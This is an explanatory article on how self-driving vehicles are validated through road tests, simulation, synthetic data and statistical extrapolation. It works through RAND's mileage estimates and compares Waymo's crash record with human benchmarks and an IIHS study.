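# Validating self-driving vehicles with road tests, simulation and statistical extrapolation, and how far synthetic data can be trusted

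## Learned driving systems and the three kinds of safety evidence

A self-driving vehicle can steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver, using hardware and software called an *automated driving system*. Large parts of such a system today are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from recorded examples rather than following rules written by engineers, so nobody can establish that the vehicle is safe by reading its code. Developers and regulators instead rely on tests on real roads, simulations of traffic, and statistical estimates of failure rates that are too low to observe directly. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal for a global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing together, according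 to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

A typical test case is a child who steps out between parked cars at dusk. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the US road-safety regulator's inquiry, describes a similar case on the morning of 23 January 2026 near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car with no safety operator on board struck the child, who suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, quoted in Education Week (2026), its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

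### From sensors to brakes

A modular design splits the driving task among separate programs. Perception software turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of objects and their positions. In the example, that list should include the child half hidden behind a parked car. Localisation software works out where the vehicle is. Planning software chooses a trajectory (a path with a speed at every point) based partly on where the child is likely to go. Control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this chain.

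An end-to-end design replaces part or all of the chain with a learned mapping from sensor data to driving. PilotNet, an early example from 2016, was trained on human demonstrations to turn front-camera images into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that trajectories have since become the dominant output, and a controller turns the trajectory into steering and braking. Many of these newer systems still compute object positions or a map of free space as intermediate steps. They count as end-to-end because developers train those steps to improve the final plan.

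The perception team on a modular system may tune its detector to a benchmark that has little to do with planning, where missing a child 12 metres ahead lowers the score no more than missing a van at the far end of the street. End-to-end training reduces that mismatch, but when an end-to-end system fails to brake, engineers may struggle to tell whether it missed the child, misjudged the child's path or chose the wrong trajectory. Guan and colleagues add that joint training can produce shortcuts, in which a network relies heavily on the car's own speed and underuses the camera.

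An engineer can specify how much the brakes must slow the car within a set number of milliseconds of the command, and test them against that specification, but no one can write an equivalent for recognising a child from pixels in every coat, posture and light. Developers use training examples instead. These are a poor substitute for a specification of driving decisions, because a recorded trajectory shows only what one driver did on one occasion. Guan and colleagues point out that this trajectory is not universally optimal, and that once the vehicle strays slightly from it, following the rest of the recording may be infeasible or even undesirable.

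Partial specifications do exist. Software can check a planned trajectory for collisions, road departure and discomfort before the vehicle follows it. But a collision check covers only the objects that perception has reported, so it would overlook a child whom the detector missed. Written requirements for the whole vehicle tend to be general. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft UN regulation, describes the regulation's performance requirements as qualitative. NHTSA opened the Santa Monica inquiry to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, a standard that nobody has reduced to a formula covering every street.

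### The terms of a safety claim

The *system under test* is the exact version of the driving system, or of one component such as the pedestrian detector, that a test examines. NHTSA's notice names the "5th Generation ADS" on an estimated 3,067 vehicles. That name is specific enough for an investigation but probably not for a test result, because a software update can change how the car reacts to the child.

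The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. Sidley writes that the draft UN rules require manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. If the description excludes low light, the case of the child at dusk is outside the domain, and the system should not be driving in those conditions.

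A domain lists what can happen but not how often. The *operational distribution* gives the frequency of each kind of situation when the system drives within its domain. Two fleets may share a domain, but one that drives in the evenings on residential streets near playgrounds will encounter the child far more often than one that serves an airport.

A *scenario* is a short stretch of traffic, described by its road, conditions, participants and their movements over time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) sets out four levels of detail. A functional scenario is written in plain language, such as "A child steps out between parked cars at dusk". An abstract scenario puts the same content in machine-readable form. A logical scenario adds ranges, for instance a car speed between 20 and 50 km/h and a child who appears 5 to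 30 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes every value and is the only kind that can run as a test.

*Failure* means whichever event a study counts, and the choice changes the result. NHTSA's notice lists the Santa Monica collision as one crash, one injury incident and no fatality incident. A study of fatalities would count that drive as a success. A study of missed detections might too, if Waymo's account is right.

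*Residual risk* is the rate of failure that remains in operation after testing and repair. Zhao and colleagues express it as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution:

θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x runs over all concrete scenarios in the domain, Op(x) is the operational distribution, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise. Suppose one scenario in ten million involves a child at dusk, and the system fails in one in a hundred of those. These failures contribute one in a billion to θ. In a place where such scenarios were a hundred times as common, the same software would have a hundred times as large a contribution to θ from them.

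*Black-box testing* uses only the system's inputs and outputs. The tester supplies camera images of the child and records whether a brake command follows. Because this requires no knowledge of the network's internals, an outside assessor can test either a modular or an end-to-end system this way.

### One braking decision in open and closed loop

A driving system's outputs affect its next inputs in *closed-loop* testing but not in *open-loop* testing.

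Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h when a child appears 12 metres ahead and stands still, and full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. Once braking begins, the car needs 5 metres to stop. A human driver who brakes half a second after the child appears stops almost 3 metres short of the child. A system that takes a full second to brake hits the child at about 15 km/h.

Suppose a test vehicle recorded the human driver's stop, and a tester now plays this recording to the slower system. The system commands full braking one second in, when the recorded car has already been slowing for half a second. The images at that moment come from a car doing 17 km/h with the child 4.5 metres away. That car could stop in under 2 metres, so the late command looks adequate. A score that compares the recorded car's position at that moment with where the car would be under the system's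 control shows an error of about 0.9 metres.

In closed loop, a simulator moves the car according to the system's own commands. After one second without braking, the car is still doing 30 km/h and the child is 3.7 metres away, but the car needs 5 metres to stop. The system's delay has changed the situation it must now handle. Open-loop evaluation cannot capture this effect. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery as the things open-loop evaluation does not measure.

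Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores for seven driving systems. The distance between planned and recorded positions did not predict the closed-loop driving score in CARLA, a widely used simulator. The system with the smallest position error, UniAD, had the second-worst driving score (37.7, against 65.9 for the best). They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of scores they print give about −0.14, and with so few systems neither figure is distinguishable from zero. They also cite an earlier finding that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without any information about what was in the road.

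One better open-loop score, which checks the planned trajectory for collisions, road departures and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems. Some systems still ranked differently on the two tests. SafeDrive, which scored best on avoiding collisions, came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. Part of the disagreement therefore reflects what each score rewards, and a high closed-loop score is not in itself a measure of safety.

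Some tests fall between the two. In the benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator generates new observations as the tested car moves, but all other road users follow recorded paths. A recorded child would keep walking whatever the car did, even though a real child might jump back.

### The ladder from software to the road

Testers can also choose how much of the equipment is physical. The scale below includes the "in-the-loop" levels defined by Lambertenghi and colleagues, followed by the test track and the public road.

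| Rung | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing physical | The driving logic (as a model), the vehicle, its sensors, the street and the child |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The vehicle, its sensors, the street and the child |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the on-board computer | Sensor inputs, the street and the child, and usually the vehicle's motion |
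| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The vehicle, with its brakes and tyres | The child and other traffic, and some or all of the sensor inputs |
| Test track | The vehicle, its sensors, the road surface and the light | Nothing by computer, but the event is staged and a dummy replaces the child |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

Each stage of testing checks something that testers had to assume in the stage before. Software-in-the-loop testing can reveal a programming error that the model of the driving logic did not contain. Adding the real computer shows whether the brake command arrives in time, and adding the real vehicle shows how far it slides on a wet street. Only track and road tests expose every sensor to real scenes under real lighting, such as dusk.

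Labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" can cover different setups. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a vehicle-in-the-loop platform, AD-VILS, with physical brakes and steering, physical localisation and a physical control computer, but simulated traffic and simulated perception inputs. Another setup they cite, Sim-on-Wheels, also keeps the real sensors and adds virtual road users to their output. A failure to notice a virtual child would mean different things in the two setups. They therefore propose that researchers state what is real for each of six components: scenario, actors, perception, localisation, actuation and control computer.

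### Three ways to make a synthetic child

*Synthetic data* are sensor data or scenarios that come wholly or partly from a simulator or a generative model. In a fully simulated scene, a program such as CARLA uses an explicit model of the street, the parked cars, the child and the low sun to compute what each sensor would receive. The tester sets every quantity, so they know exactly where the child is and can move the child half a metre and rerun the test. The images are only as realistic as the simulator's models of surfaces, light and sensors.

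Learned models can generate the scene instead. Some are world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop and can produce synthetic video. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) gives Cosmos-Transfer1 as an example that accepts several kinds of controlling input. The pictures may resemble camera footage more closely than a conventional simulator's do, but a video generator need not contain any explicit geometry, so the tester may have to check that the child in the picture has the intended height and distance. In neural rendering, a related technique, a network reconstructs a scene from recordings and draws it from new viewpoints. Lambertenghi and colleagues count its output as synthetic even though the appearance comes from real measurements.

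An *altered recording* is real sensor data that a tester has deliberately changed in part. The tester might darken an afternoon drive to dusk, or insert a child between two cars in the recording. The unaltered parts keep their real texture, noise and clutter, which is the main advantage of this method, but an inserted object may have the wrong shadow or edges. These tests are normally open-loop, because the recording doesn't change in response to what the driving system does. A simulator such as VISTA 2.0 loosens that restriction by combining sensor views synthesised from real drives with a simulated vehicle.

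### What each kind of evidence is for

Assessors use road testing to estimate how often the system fails in everyday traffic. Zhao and colleagues treat miles on the road as a random sample of scenarios from the operational distribution, so common situations dominate the sample and rare ones hardly appear. The inference is valid only if the test matches the operation to which the claim applies, with the same system and the same mix of streets, hours and weather. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving.

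Simulation lets testers find out what the system does in situations they choose. Overnight, they can simulate a child stepping out in front of the car at a thousand different distances. This assumes that the system would behave the same way on the road, and the *reality gap*, the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart, measures how far that assumption is wrong. Even a perfect simulator would not show how often the system would fail on the road, because the tester chose how often the child appeared. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults and barely reduce the residual risk.

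*Statistical extrapolation* means estimating a system's future failure rate from the failures observed so far, even if there were none. The simplest models assume that the rate is constant and that each mile or scenario is independent of the others. Zhao and colleagues accept these assumptions as useful approximations but warn that software updates and changing surroundings can make them invalid. For example, dusk falls hours after school ends in summer, but by late autumn, in much of Europe and North America, it falls while children are still on their way home. If the system is weak in low light, a failure rate estimated from summer driving will be too low for November, however many miles the estimate is based on.

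## Why road testing alone cannot show safety before release

Google's self-driving cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, estimated how many miles would be enough to show that such cars are safe. The estimates ranged from a few million miles to hundreds of billions, depending on the type of failure and the question asked, and the report concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. That argument can now be checked against the record of Waymo, the successor to Google's project, whose robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

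### How long a clean record has to be

Let F be the probability that a car has a failure in any given mile. Its reliability, R = 1 − F, is the probability that it gets through the mile without one. If the failure rate is constant and failures in different miles are independent, the probability of n failure-free miles is Rⁿ.

Take a death as the failure. Traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock use this rate as their benchmark. A self-driving car with exactly the same rate might get through a test without killing anyone, simply by luck, so the test has to be long enough to make such luck rare. A confidence level C of 95% means that a car at the benchmark rate would finish with a clean record only 5% of the time. The required distance therefore satisfies Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

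n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure and adds that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the distance. Kalra and Paddock assume an average speed of 25 mph, so the fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year.

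When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost equal to −F, and the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/F. The test must therefore be long enough that a car at the benchmark rate would cause three deaths on average. A system twice as safe as human drivers would still cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would complete them without a death only 22% of the time. Even a system ten times as safe would have at least one death in about a quarter of such tests. For this reason, Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound.

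Shorter tests provide very little evidence about deaths. In 2016 Paddock told reporters that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*. A system ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

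A test drive with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, the tester has to observe failures. If x failures occur, the standard deviation of the count is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to observe that many, which would take 400 years.

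Kalra and Paddock then ask what it would take to show that a system is better than human drivers. Let H be the human rate and λ the system's true rate. The observed rate has to lie far enough below H that chance is an unlikely explanation, which leads to

n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 is the value for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. If the system is 20% safer, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance the system would cause 43 deaths on average, against 54 at the human rate.

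However, a system with this true rate would record a higher rate in about half of all tests, and those tests would fail to show the improvement. The 5-billion-mile test therefore has a *power*, or chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, of only 50%. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the required distance to more than 11 billion miles. For a system only 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years.

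The same formulas give much shorter distances for more common failures:

| Human benchmark per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to bound the rate | Miles to estimate it within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

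*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites similar totals from Mobileye (30 billion miles) and Volvo (5 billion), calculated for different targets. It objects that these models and RAND's all rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above, and it matters little for the larger figures, which rest on dozens of expected deaths. It does matter for a fleet with only a handful of fatal crashes, such as Waymo's today.

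### The premises of the argument

The step from these distances to the conclusion that developers cannot prove safety by driving depends on five premises:

1. The failure that matters is rare.
2. The developer must prove safety before release.
3. The system stays the same throughout the test.
4. The test roads represent later use.
5. The assessor knows nothing about the system except its miles and its failures.

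Even the distances in the table are too short if the software changes or the later roads are harder. They may be longer than necessary if a more common kind of failure is an acceptable measure, if release can come before proof of safety, or if the assessor can use other knowledge.

If the assessor counts injuries instead of deaths, a hundred cars could drive the required 3.9 million miles in about two months, provided no injuries occurred. But to infer the death rate from injury data, the assessor has to assume that the system's crashes cause as many deaths per injury as human drivers' crashes do.

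Testers can try self-driving cars on public roads before release with a trained person ready to take over. The record then reflects the person as well as the software, so engineers have to work out what the car would have done alone. Without that person, a test as long as those in the table exposes the public to much the same risk as release. The 8.8-billion-mile test would result in 96 deaths if the cars caused as many deaths per mile as human drivers.

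Developers have avoided this problem by releasing gradually. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach, with pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. But developers still have to justify the first driverless miles with evidence gathered beforehand. According to its safety hub, the web page where it publishes its crash record, Waymo decides whether a software release is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from many kinds of test. It uses the crash statistics as a check after deployment.

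Waymo's software changes repeatedly, and its crash statistics pool all versions. Waymo argues that splitting the mileage into smaller portions would reduce statistical power, and that safety researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the fleet has affected road safety so far, but it gives weaker support to claims about the version now on the road, which may perform differently from earlier ones.

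Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles on older versions and then 20 million on a new one that causes serious-injury crashes three times as often. The rate pooled across all versions rises by only 18%. If the old rate was one such crash per 90 million miles, which is about Waymo's, the new version has roughly even odds of driving its 20 million miles without one, in which case the record would not reveal the change.

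Problems show up sooner in the more common types of crash. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled the previous year as the fleet grew, but that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. Updates so far have therefore probably not made ordinary crashes more frequent, although a change in the mix of streets the cars drive on could also lower the rate.

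**Representative roads.** Freeways have been the clearest test of the premise that test roads are representative. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. During the pause, it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

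On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into another freeway construction zone. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News reports that, according to the department, the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

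Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not shown how Waymo's cars would behave at a freeway construction site, and a software fix had not solved the problem. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. If so, they did not raise its crash rate, which would have looked just as good if the department had not intervened.

Unexpected problems also occurred on surface streets. CBS News lists a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, after robotaxis passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. It also lists a pause in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets.

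Kalra and Paddock assume that the tester knows nothing about the car in advance. In practice, an assessor may also have results from simulation, near misses and earlier versions of the car. Using them can reduce the test distance needed, but it requires further assumptions.

The calculation treats the human rate, H, as exactly known, which Kalra and Paddock admit is optimistic. One year's deaths are only a sample of the underlying risk, and many injuries and crashes are never reported to the police. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a developer that started its test in 1994 would have had to meet a much stricter standard by 2013. Treating H as uncertain increases the number of miles required.

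### What Waymo's fleet has shown

The strongest objection to the mileage argument is that Waymo has now driven the required miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table below compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

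| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The overall counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that crashes occur independently and that the human rate is exact, so they reflect only random variation in Waymo's count. Such variation cannot plausibly explain reductions this large, though errors in the human benchmark might explain part of them.

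The benchmark comes from Scanlon and Kusano (2023), researchers at Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used it in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles. It combines police crash records with estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Several choices affect the result.

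A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo gives the 2022 national rates as 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the crash rate would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is. Kalra and Paddock use a crash rate, 190 per 100 million miles, so their benchmark is too strict for a fleet.

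Federal estimates suggest that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If some of those also go unreported, the human rates for them in the table are too low, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

Location has the largest effect on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo weights that rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and denser areas generally have more crashes. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages.

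The human rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in cars of every age. It is the right baseline for judging whether robotaxis improve on present traffic, but it is less useful for comparing them with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The age of the car, at least, seems to make little difference to the comparison. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, still under peer review, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

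### The Insurance Institute's check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, examined the record with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, started from crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must send to the US road-safety regulator. Until 2025 operators had to report even the slightest contact, whereas human drivers typically have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, and often do not report it even then.

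To make the two sets of crashes comparable, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that happened off public roads or under manual driving, or were not crashes. They classed 159 of the remaining 736 as certainly or possibly worth reporting to the police. Waymo cars without a human driver accounted for 64 of those.

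The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the 82% in Waymo's own figures for a later and much longer period.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement about reporting is subjective, but they offer a check. Police involvement appeared in 68% of the reports they classed as definitely worth reporting and in 16% of those they classed as not. The study also relies on Waymo for its mileage, so only its assessment of the crashes is independent.

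Road type also limits the result. The researchers excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened, because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Even on the remaining roads, Waymo's cars probably drove on a different mix of streets than human drivers did. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. No mileage figures by speed limit exist, so nobody can say how much of the difference in crash rates comes from slower streets.

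Another caveat, which applies only to injuries, is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to be hurt. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the occupied cars. Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, is about as large as its reduction in injuries.

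Results for single cities are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers according to the preprint, and 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison is based on only two Waymo crashes in a little over half a million miles. Waymo's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.5 for human drivers, so the result doesn't show whether Waymo is safer or less safe than human drivers in Austin.

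In San Francisco, with 25 crashes, the reduction was 35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 58%. Waymo reports a much larger reduction there, 90%, but only for injury crashes. This difference in the crashes counted explains part of the gap. When Teoh and colleagues count only injury crashes there, Waymo's rate is 76% lower.

Differences in the human benchmarks explain much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes as Waymo does raises it to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks nearly agree after the same correction. San Francisco is probably different because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area around the city, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Against the corrected IIHS benchmark,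 Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64% below that of human drivers instead of 90%.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles almost exactly match the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but that calculation requires a record without deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, an article on a collision of 27 August 2026, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars and says the cars were not considered at fault. In two of the crashes, human drivers hit empty Waymos from behind, one in standstill traffic and the other slowing to turn into a parking lot. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against the side of an empty Waymo.

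Three fatal crashes in 271 million miles come to 1.1 per 100 million miles. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.2. (The article gives no dates for the crashes, and the mileage stops at the end of June, so the true rate may be slightly lower.)

This figure looks the same as the 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but theirs counts people killed on all roads, while the fleet's counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. A better benchmark comes from the data of Teoh and colleagues, which cover non-freeway roads in four of the areas where Waymo operates, although they include all types of vehicle. Human drivers there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

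At that rate, 271 million miles would produce six fatal-crash involvements. Waymo had three, half as many, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 90% below the human rate to 47% above it, so the mileage is compatible with either a large reduction in fatal crashes or none. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference, so it does not report fatal crashes separately.

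Apparently none of the crashes were the robotaxi's fault. If only at-fault crashes are counted, the benchmark must also leave out human drivers who were not at fault. If half of the human involvements were blameless, the expected number for Waymo would fall from six to three, and a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have a 5% chance of recording zero, which is at the edge of conventional statistical significance. The result depends on the share of blameless drivers and on whether police assign blame in the same way when one of the cars has no driver.

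If Waymo's true fatal-crash rate is half the human rate, the fleet will need roughly 950 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 560 million, which is too low because it uses a normal approximation. *Automated Driving System Safety* warns about this kind of error when fatal crashes are few.

The evidence on injuries is far stronger than the evidence on deaths, but it cannot simply be used to estimate deaths, because Waymo's mix of crashes differs from that of human drivers. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Some types of crash are deadlier than others, so the human ratio of deaths to injuries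 may not apply to Waymo.

The few serious crashes on record add to the doubt about whether Waymo's serious crashes are fatal as often as human drivers' are. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death through June, and Westword counts three fatal crashes by late August. These may be the same three. If so, every serious crash was fatal, whereas the human benchmarks suggest about one in ten is. Three crashes are too few to establish a different ratio, but they don't support the assumption that it is the same.

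### New cities, new versions and new companies

Waymo's record shows that driving can establish whether an automated vehicle is safer than human drivers when measured by injuries, including serious ones. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's formulas, which require enormous distances to confirm a 20% improvement but only a few million miles to confirm an 80% reduction in injuries. Their forecasts assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which has turned out to be far too small, as Waymo now reports driving millions of miles a week. Waymo's evidence all came after release, though, and it concerns one company's cars on surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

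Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless Waymo rides in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo starts with no local miles in each new area, and a clean record there is weak evidence of safety until it has driven many. It has had no crash with a serious injury in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as they are would have a 15% chance of having none. That chance falls to about 3% for the 21 million miles in Austin, where human drivers would have had between three and four. Experience in other cities makes a good result in a new one more likely, but how much more depends on how similar the streets, weather and drivers are. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the places where Waymo expands next.

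The number of miles needed to test a new software version depends on the claim being tested. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles on comparable streets, so about 14 million miles without one would show that the version has a lower rate. Waymo can drive that far in weeks. Showing with the same confidence that the version causes fewer serious crashes than Waymo's own past average would take about 270 million miles without one, as many as the company has driven in its history. A large fleet can therefore soon confirm that an update has not made its cars worse than human drivers, but serious crashes alone are too rare to rule out in practice that the update has made them worse than before.

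A new company lacks the fleet and driving history to show safety through road testing, and outsiders may not know its mileage. Operators in the United States must report crashes, but not how far they drive or whether a person was supervising. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

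Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in 2025, at first with a human driver in the car. By late July 2026 it had accumulated about 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Electrek, roughly one seven-hundredth of Waymo's total. Miles with a driver on board cannot simply be added to these, since the driver may have prevented crashes. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had one or two police-reported crashes over 380,000 miles. Even if Tesla had none, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate. Human drivers would be expected to have only 0.008 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a record of none would provide almost no evidence about Tesla's fatal crash rate.

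## Estimating rare failures from limited road data

Statistical extrapolation uses observed events to draw conclusions about rarer or later ones. RAND's figure of 275 million miles is based only on miles driven and deaths, but testers can also use prior knowledge of the design, the car's improvement after repairs, its near misses and separate tests of its sensors. Each of these requires its own assumption about how the observed events relate to the unobserved ones.

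### Starting from partial prior knowledge

Bayesian inference treats the unknown failure rate as a quantity with a probability distribution. The *prior* distribution expresses what the assessor believes before the test, and the test results turn it into a *posterior*. When a test produces few failures or none, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that such a choice adds assumptions nobody has justified. Their alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, asks the assessor for only three numbers:

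- ε, the engineering goal, which is the failure rate the developers were trying to achieve
- θ, the assessor's confidence before road testing that the system has met that goal
- p_l, the lowest failure rate that present vehicle technology allows

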